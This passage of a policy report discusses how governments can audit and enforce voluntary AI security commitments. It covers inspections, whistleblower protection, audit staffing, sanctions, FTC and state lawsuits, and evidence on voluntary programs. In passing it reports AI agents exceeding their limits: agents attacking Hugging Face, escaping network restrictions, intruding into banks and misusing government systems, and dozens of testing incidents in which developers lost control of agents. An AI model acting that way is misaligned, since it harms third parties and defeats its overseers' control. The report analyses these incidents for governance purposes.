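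The agreement should list the sites inspectors can visit, including data centers that the developer rents. The owner of a rented data center also has to consent, and may refuse because other customers use the building. The agreement should also specify what inspectors can copy, how they must protect it, and whether they can interview employees without a manager present.

A company can withdraw its consent at any time, so inspection by agreement is weakest when the company has something serious to hide. The parties can make refusal less attractive by agreeing that the government will record it as a failed check, so that an unexplained refusal looks no better than a bad inspection report.

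### People who know what inspectors do not

Every method in the table depends on someone knowing where to look, and employees often do. Former employees of leading AI companies have described a lax approach to safety and security, according to an article that Mitch and colleagues cite. An employee can tell an auditor that the company left its most dangerous model out of the audit, an omission that the auditor may have no other way to discover.

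People who report problems risk their jobs and careers. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after press reports. California's law on advanced AI developers now protects some employees who report serious dangers, but staff elsewhere may have less protection.

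Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their proposed government-enforced regime, but not in their outlines of procurement and industry certification. A voluntary standard could still require each developer to:

- write a ban on retaliation into its employment contracts, so that employees can enforce it in court
- state that confidentiality agreements do not prevent reports to the government about breaches of the standard
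- cover contractors and the auditor's own staff
- name a person outside the company who can receive reports and keep the source's name secret

These promises are weaker than a statute. An employee may have to pay a lawyer to enforce them, and a company can find another excuse to dismiss someone. Classified work needs a separate reporting channel, since an employee who sends secret information to the wrong person may commit a crime. Some reports will also be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, so investigators should look for logs or other evidence before they accuse a company.

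### How many audits are possible?

US health-privacy enforcement shows how having too few staff can undermine a good rule. At the low point, there were 60 investigators. If each had checked one organization a week, they would have needed over 300 years to visit every organization the law covers. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to assess the protection of electronic records properly. A small staff may be tempted to make each audit shallower so that it can report more of them.

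AI has far fewer leading developers, but each takes much more work to examine. The number of audits an organization can do in a year is roughly

number of staff × working weeks ÷ staff-weeks per audit

Suppose CAISI or a private evaluator has 30 qualified people, each with 40 weeks a year for this work, or 1,200 staff-weeks in total. If testing a model takes five people four weeks, that is enough to test 60 models a year. If a full audit of a company takes ten people 12 weeks, it is enough for only ten audits.

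One full audit of each of the six companies in the accord would take 720 staff-weeks. The remaining 480 staff-weeks would allow 24 model tests, or four per company. Rechecking a fifth of the audit work would take another 144 staff-weeks and reduce the number of tests to 16. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a few dozen skilled people could cover the leading American developers, while a team of ten could not.

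Even if the yearly total is sufficient, staff can also run short when audits and tests overlap. If two full audits are under way, 20 of the 30 people are busy, and the other 10 can test only two models at a time. A third company that wants to release a model that month has to either wait or release it without a test, which OpenAI's legislative proposal would allow if CAISI missed its deadline.

Private auditors could provide more staff, but some already advise developers and would have to decline to audit those clients. Developers also compete for the same experts and can usually pay more. A government can ease the shortage by asking companies to announce release dates early, automating routine checks and paying to train new auditors. If there are still too few auditors, the government would do better to examine the most dangerous models thoroughly than to check every model briefly.

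## Making a breach costly without a regulator's powers

An audit may show that a developer has broken its promises, but the finding will change little unless it costs the developer something. A company that weighs only costs and benefits will comply if

S < q × L

To deter a company from breaking the standard, the amount it would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, has to exceed what it saves by the breach. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping the security work on a new model, and auditors would notice 30 percent of the time. The loss would then have to be more than about $167 million.

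| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter a $50 million saving |
|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million |
| 30% | $167 million |
| 60% | $83 million |
| 90% | $56 million |

Doubling the chance of detecting a breach halves the penalty needed to deter it. A government that cannot impose large fines can often negotiate better audits instead.

A smaller threat can deter a developer more than a larger one if the developer thinks the government is more likely to carry it out. Suppose officials have a 30 percent chance of finding a breach and threaten a $1 billion loss, but the developer sees only a 10 percent chance that they would impose it after finding one. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $30 million, so breaking the standard still pays. A $200 million loss that the developer thinks is 90 percent likely to be imposed after a breach is found has an expected cost of $54 million and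 would deter it. Threatening to shut out a company whose models the military needs may therefore achieve less than a smaller threat.

The condition describes deliberate cheating, but a developer can also break a standard without knowing it, for example when its agents get into a system that nobody is watching. If penalties are heavy, a company that finds such a breach first may keep quiet. Suppose exposure would cost it $200 million and is 30 percent likely. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $60 million, and the company will report itself only if reporting costs less than that. For a deliberate breach that saved $50 million, the penalty after a voluntary report should therefore be more than the $50 million saved but less than $60 million. An honest mistake saved the company nothing, so the government can be much more lenient.

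### The available sanctions

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | The government or the standards body | An agreed deadline for repairs | Ignoring the plan costs nothing by itself |
| Publication | Whoever may release the audit result | Permission to publish | Customers may not care |
| Decertification | The certifier | A certificate that buyers look for | Does not affect firms that never had one |
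| Contract termination | A customer, including a government agency | A security clause | The customer may need the model |
| Loss of early access or help | The agency that provides it | A benefit reserved for members | Can harm the government too |
| Higher insurance premiums | The insurer | A policy that refers to the standard | Rich companies can do without insurance |
| Investor suit | Shareholders | A false statement or neglected duty that caused a loss | Slow, and insurers may pay |
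| General law | Regulators and prosecutors | A statute that fits the conduct | Usually punishes a lie or a harm, not the breach itself |

Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance regimes for AI. All three include corrective plans, but only the one that Congress would create includes graduated penalties.

Publishing a company's failure is the simplest penalty to set up. For a company worth $500 billion, a loss of $167 million is only a thirtieth of 1 percent of its value, so the threat of publication could be enough to deter it if customers or investors cared even slightly. It is uncertain whether they would. The notice should name the requirement the company failed to meet and the date by which it must fix the problem, since a vague warning is easy to dismiss.

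Investors can sue a company that misled them about its security, but in a federal securities fraud case they generally have to show that it did so knowingly or recklessly. They can also sue directors for ignoring a serious danger. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, shareholders argued that the board had failed to oversee safety. A Delaware judge let the main claim proceed in 2021, noting that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, weakening the effect on the directors.

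The September accord's board committee could therefore matter even if the government never sees its reports. If the committee received a warning and did nothing, its inaction would give shareholders evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, and a listing would give it many more shareholders who could sue.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It needs no AI statute to do so, and a voluntary promise can be enough to bring a company within its reach. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if:

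1. the company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead
2. a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled
3. the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a customer's choices

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed. Suppose a developer advertises that only 40 employees can copy its model's weights when 400 can. The claim is specific and false, so the FTC would mainly have to show that it mattered to customers, and it might well matter to a bank choosing between two models.

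In 2020 the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of promising "end-to-end" encryption while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to a security program, but paid no fine. BBB National Programs points to more recent cases over unsupported claims about AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

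The FTC can also charge a developer with unfairness, which does not require a false statement. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This could apply to a developer that made no promises about security but left customers' records exposed. The charge fits the theft of model weights less well, because the immediate victim is the developer and any harm to consumers may come later.

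Vague wording protects a company against a deception charge, because the FTC has to identify something false. "We take security seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. The promises that the six companies made in December 2026 vary widely in this respect:

- A company either has or has not hired an external auditor by 31 December, so a false claim to have done so would be easy to prove.
- A company that "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January has kept its word if it tried and failed.
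- The companies promised controls that monitor models in "critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has fully defined those areas.

The White House published these promises, but the FTC would have a stronger case if each company repeated them to customers in its own name. A government could ask every signatory to post the same factual sentence, giving the auditor's name, the date work began and the models covered. Lawyers will usually advise a company to say less, but a company that omitted the standard sentence would stand out.

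Even a successful case may cost the company little at first. FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but the agency usually cannot get them for a first deceptive statement. Instead it gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 order. A precise enough order can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the laboratory LabMD to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do.

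### The FTC's inquiry and the states' cases

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord was signed, a senior FTC official confirmed an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), so the accord did not prompt it.

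On 14 October the agency sent each of the two companies a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that the FTC uses such demands to investigate particular conduct and a different tool to study a market in general.

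The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its share offering to investors. In the offering documents, Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). As of 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

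The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyze incidents. Outside evaluators could become more cautious about what they write down if they expect investigators to ask for it.

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the community shares. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had allegedly assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. If the state can prove that OpenAI said this, it can challenge a much more specific statement than a general promise to be safe.

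The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The gap would be most damaging if OpenAI had suggested the 27 were the full list. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

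In response to California's allegations, OpenAI said that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents and held both named defendants responsible for each, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading messages instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices.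 The order could matter more than the money, because OpenAI could not withdraw from it as it could from a voluntary agreement.

A group of attorneys general from other states sued OpenAI in October over the safety of its chatbot. Arizona has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by AI agents, according to 24 часа's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. The investigation may not lead to charges.

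### False statements to a government customer

The False Claims Act gives the US government a stronger remedy against its own contractors. A company is liable if it knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an executive cannot safely sign a security attestation without checking it. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim.

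In January 2021, for example, the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case that a whistleblower had started.

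The whistleblower received $851,000. The Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and normally gives them 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. An employee who knows that an attestation is false therefore has a financial reason to report it, so the Act makes false attestations more likely to be detected as well as more costly.

The government can use the Act against an AI developer only if it is paying the developer and the security statement matters to the payment. The companies receive no payment under the September accord, so a false statement about the accord alone would not be enough. An agency could instead put the same requirements in a contract and ask for a signed statement before it pays. It would also have to act when it discovers a breach, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that continuing to pay despite actual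 knowledge of a violation is very strong evidence that the requirement did not matter.

### How nuclear operators police one another

US nuclear companies built one of the best-known systems of peer enforcement after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. They did so because another serious accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

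The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to examine each plant about every two years. It then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings aren't public, but INPO has shown them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could damage their own businesses.

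Insurance adds financial pressure to the embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO could put its right to operate at risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up these pressures with its power to shut a plant down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure depended on that regulator. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

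### Could AI companies do the same?

President Trump said the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. That is less demanding than INPO's system, in which members police one another. Under the accord, each company's audit reports stay with its board, so the other five companies may never learn that one has failed.

AI companies share some of the consequences of each other's mistakes. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. The FTC's inquiry is also industry-wide. Each company therefore has some reason to care how carefully the others work.

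But in the 1980s most electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could help a struggling plant without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and one company's scandal can increase another's sales. They also would not want a competitor's engineers to see their trade secrets. With only six companies, one that rated another harshly could easily be rated harshly in return, so all six might prefer to be lenient. They have no mutual insurer that can require membership, and no federal regulator has a general power to shut down their models.

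A modified version might still help. An outside body could employ the inspectors, rate all six companies on the same scale, and show the results to their chief executives and the government at one meeting. The ratings would cover only security, which would limit the antitrust risk and the loss of secrets. Without a regulator, this would probably work better on a company that cares about its reputation than on one that has decided to ignore the standard.

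### Starting gently and keeping something in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described how to combine mild and severe sanctions. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension, and finally loss of the license. A regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only if the company doesn't cooperate. Most cases should end near the base, partly because the company knows that harsher sanctions could follow.

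Persuasion costs less than punishment and does not antagonize companies that made an honest mistake. But if the first response is always a friendly letter, a company can put off the security work without penalty until somebody notices. Deliberate or dangerous breaches, such as leaving model weights exposed to a foreign spy, should therefore draw a stronger first response than a letter allowing 30 days to reply.

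For a less urgent breach, such as a failure to hire the promised auditor, a government without a regulator could agree on these steps in advance:

1. Within a week, officials ask for a written explanation and a new date.
2. After 30 days, an auditor chosen by a neutral body examines the company at the company's expense.
3. After 60 days, the government publishes the failure.
4. After 90 days, agencies withdraw routine help and end contracts that require the standard.
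5. If the company has falsely claimed to comply, officials send the evidence to the FTC, or to the Justice Department if a federal contract is involved.

The government lacks the most severe penalty, an order to stop operating the model. Without it, a developer can calculate the most it could lose and decide to accept that risk. Suppose publication of a breach would cost a developer $10 million, losing government help $5 million, and losing federal contracts $50 million in profit. The total is $65 million, so a breach that saves $50 million is worth the risk unless the chance of detection is above about 77 percent. A developer with no federal contracts would lose only $15 million, so even certain detection would not deter it.

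Officials can improvise the most severe measure, as they did with export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. But if they can also impose it on companies that comply with the standard, it gives companies little reason to comply.

A law held in reserve would be more predictable. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. The administration could publish a draft bill now and promise to send it to Congress if any signatory misses an agreed deadline by more than 90 days. Companies would give the threat less weight because the administration cannot promise that Congress would pass the bill, but they would at least know which failure would send it to Congress and what the law would require.

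## How well voluntary standards have been kept

A government has less need for sanctions if companies keep their promises without them. Most of the evidence on AI companies comes from what they have published about themselves. Researchers know more about older industries, where firms reported pollution and accidents for years and researchers could compare those that joined a voluntary program with those that stayed out.

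### The promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

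The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got all three available points. The study gives the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another because Palantir gets full marks in a chart but zero in the text.

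These scores measure what companies disclose, not how secure they are. A company that keeps its weights on isolated computers but never mentions it would score zero, while one that publishes a page about access controls its engineers ignore would get the point. Wang and colleagues accept that describing defenses in too much detail can weaken them. But for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

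The scoring is also inconsistent about promises that don't apply to a company. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, which raised the average for that promise from 84 percent to 92 percent. Companies that mostly do not develop models got no similar allowance on weight security, so the average for that promise is probably too low even as a measure of disclosure.

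The study cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the promises better.

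### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework, a document describing how it measures severe risks from its models and what it does about them. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", and that details were due before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

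By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to honor the commitment. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

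The count of published frameworks is reliable because anyone can check whether a document exists, but a framework can commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

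These low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop these practices. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could do much better without inventing new practices. The scores also involve judgment and cover only what a company has written down, so a company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

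All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. This weakens the most important promise made in Seoul, because a company that has never specified which risks are intolerable can always say that its new model stays within the limit.

### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent assessment of company practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. No company scored above a C+ overall.

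The table shows how the six companies in the September accord did in this index and in the White House study.

| Company | White House promises, 2024 | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Did not sign | F | D | F |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

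The two assessments rank the companies in roughly the same order, but they do not fully confirm each other because both depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, and it has to assume that their official reports are true. Its index is therefore of limited help in judging a security standard. The index's evidence also predates the break-ins of July 2026.

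Small differences between grades mean little. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and some indicators reflect its priorities, such as whether a company has endorsed a call the institute organized in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing AI (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Its models are open-weight, which could explain a low score on some safeguards, but not its lack of a framework.

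### Promises that companies rewrite

A company can also get out of a promise without breaking it, by changing the text. A scorecard that compares the company's conduct with the latest version will then show no violation.

The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which from 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

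Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development and the one that paused would fall behind in safety research. It also argued that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, a difficulty RAND expected at level 5 of its security levels for model weights.

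These are serious arguments. If five developers have similar models and one stops, customers can move to the other four within days. It is also better for a company to withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep than to leave it on its website.

Critics reply that the original pledge was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. A leading developer will nearly always have a competitor close behind, so the new condition for pausing may never be met. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. One of the index's reviewers wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable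 replacement.

Conditional pledges can also cancel each other out. If three companies each promise to stop only when the other two have stopped, none of them ever has to. A government could solve this by collecting the promises and setting a date on which they all take effect. The companies would first have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The Future of Life Institute notes that their recent statements in favor of a possible pause do not specify any of these terms.

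All four of these companies signed the Seoul pledge, which makes no exception for what competitors do. They can still claim to honor it because each sets its own thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so the acceptable level of risk can rise whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous.

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by rewriting its framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a developer that weakens the framework first may avoid a violation. The state requires developers to publish and justify any material change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the changes were sensible.

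A negotiated standard could allow changes but slow them down, so that a company could not drop a rule as soon as it became inconvenient. For example, a company might have to give 90 days' notice before weakening a commitment, and any model already in training would stay under the old version. Anyone measuring compliance should also keep scoring companies against the text they originally signed.

### Delays that no law required

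Companies also held back models and training in 2026 when no law obliged them to. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organizations, because attackers could have used its ability to find flaws in software. (The shutdown in June was different, since the government ordered it.)

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around network restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported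 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

The companies lost something by these delays, which are hard to reconcile with the view that developers always put speed first. But the delays don't show that the companies' commitments were the cause. The September accord did not cause them, because they had all begun or become public before executives signed it.

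The strongest evidence that a voluntary commitment mattered comes from OpenAI. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. The framework may well have made it easier for OpenAI's staff to insist on a pause. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and a company without a framework might also have paused to find out why.

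Anthropic, however, restricted its release of Mythos about six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, which shows that a developer can exercise restraint without that pledge. The restricted release followed an assessment of what the model could do rather than a public accident. Restricting it may also have made commercial sense, since a launch followed by a wave of hacking would have damaged the company.

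Outsiders cannot work out how often a company's own rules succeed, because they see the delays it announces but not the launches the rules should have stopped. A government could learn more by asking any company that delays a model to record which commitment applied, who made the decision and what would have to change before work resumed. If the company kept the same record for models it decided not to delay, an auditor could compare the two.

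### Why members and nonmembers are hard to compare

It is hard to tell whether a voluntary program works, because the firms that choose to join may already differ from the rest. Suppose careful firms each have two security incidents a year and careless ones each have six. If only the careful firms join a program that has no effect, its members will still have a third as many incidents per firm as non-members.

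A better method is to follow members and nonmembers over time. If members go from two incidents to one while nonmembers stay at six, there is stronger evidence that the program caused the improvement. Even then, the members may have hired better managers in the year they joined. The same difficulty arises with the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members averaged 74 percent in the White House study, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent, but the forum's members include the richest and most experienced developers.

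Selection can also work the other way, as it did in the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main US trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to follow codes on areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. For many years the association did not require outside checks, and firms that ignored the codes had little reason to fear expulsion.

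*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that US plants reported between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. The program may have given dirty companies a way to look responsible. It might also have raised expectations for the whole industry, and comparing the two groups would miss any improvement they shared. The plants could also have reported their releases inaccurately.

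In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to deal with selection more directly. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the regulatory pressure on each company, which they assumed pushed companies to join but did not directly change how much a particular plant polluted. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. That estimate would be wrong if regulatory pressure also affected a plant's emissions directly.

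The same two researchers got a very different result for safety. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care made accidents about 70 percent less likely. One possible explanation is that an explosion is hard to hide and frightens the public about every chemical company, while routine emissions attract less attention. Members would therefore have had more to gain from preventing accidents, in their own plants and in each other's, than from cutting emissions. If so, AI companies may work harder to prevent break-ins that make the news than thefts of model weights that nobody may ever detect.

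### Better results with outside audits

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, produced more encouraging results. A certified facility needs a written policy, targets and procedures, and outside auditors check that it has them. The standard does not limit a facility's pollution, and the audit results stay private.

*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied the effects of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, at more than 3,000 US facilities that regulators classed as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others did, even after the study accounted for each facility's past emissions, record of obeying the law and decision to join. Facilities were not certified at random, so differences in management quality may still explain part of the result. These facilities also had to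 obey the Clean Air Act, and the standard may work less well without a law behind it.

The table lists these programs alongside the AI promises and the payment-card standard. The results measure different things, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Program | Outside check | What a firm risked by failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises | None | Its reputation | Published evidence of compliance on 53 percent of questions |
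| Seoul commitments | Anyone can see whether a framework exists | Its reputation | 12 of 20 companies published one |
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | None required | Mostly its reputation | More pollution than at similar plants, but fewer accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Audits by a certifier | Its certificate | Bigger cuts in pollution than at other facilities |
| Payment-card standard | Yearly assessment, or a questionnaire for small merchants | Charges, or the right to accept cards | 28 to 55 percent of assessed firms met every rule between checks |

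Outside checks are the clearest difference between ISO 14001 and the early version of Responsible Care. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, after the period these studies cover. Comparing five programs cannot prove that auditing explains their different results, since they also differ in their industries, rules and members. But the comparison fits what happened in health care, defense contracting and under the electricity industry's voluntary rules, where firms left to themselves often fell short.

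The threat of losing membership may also affect who joins. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programs in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and concluded that without explicit sanctions, such as expulsion, a program is liable to attract the worst polluters. An AI standard that never expels members could likewise appeal most to developers that need a better image. With six members, however, expelling even one would leave a large part of the industry outside the standard.

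Precise wording also helped. Outsiders could count the frameworks promised in Seoul because each company had agreed to produce a specific document by a set date, but nobody could say exactly what "protecting children" required in the White House promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state what evidence would show a company has kept it, apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and require a public report, for example after six months. A six-month report on the September accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

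Whoever evaluates the accord will also need to know how secure the companies were before it took effect. An auditor could record a few figures at each company before the standards are due at the end of January, such as how many people can copy the model weights, how long intrusions go unnoticed and how often agents exceed their permissions. Repeating the measurements a year later would show what had changed. Six companies are too few for a statistical comparison with nonmembers. But if access to the weights fell sharply just after a company adopted a rule on access, and the other figures stayed the same, the rule would be a likely cause.

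## Reaching foreign developers and open-weight models

A Chinese company can sell a chatbot in Seoul, publish a model's weights worldwide, or build a model for its own government. The South Korean government can ban the chatbot from its market, but it can't take back published weights, and it may never learn about a model that runs only on a foreign state's computers. In each case, it has to work out who else in the supply chain it can hold to security standards.

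| Party | Whom a government can still bind | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company that sells into the country | Its local office, cloud hosts, app stores, business customers, public buyers | How it trains models and guards weights at home |
| Foreign company that publishes weights | Cloud hosts, model repositories, firms that adapt the model, public buyers | Private copies |
| Foreign state | Suppliers of chips and rented computing power | Whatever the state runs on its own machines |

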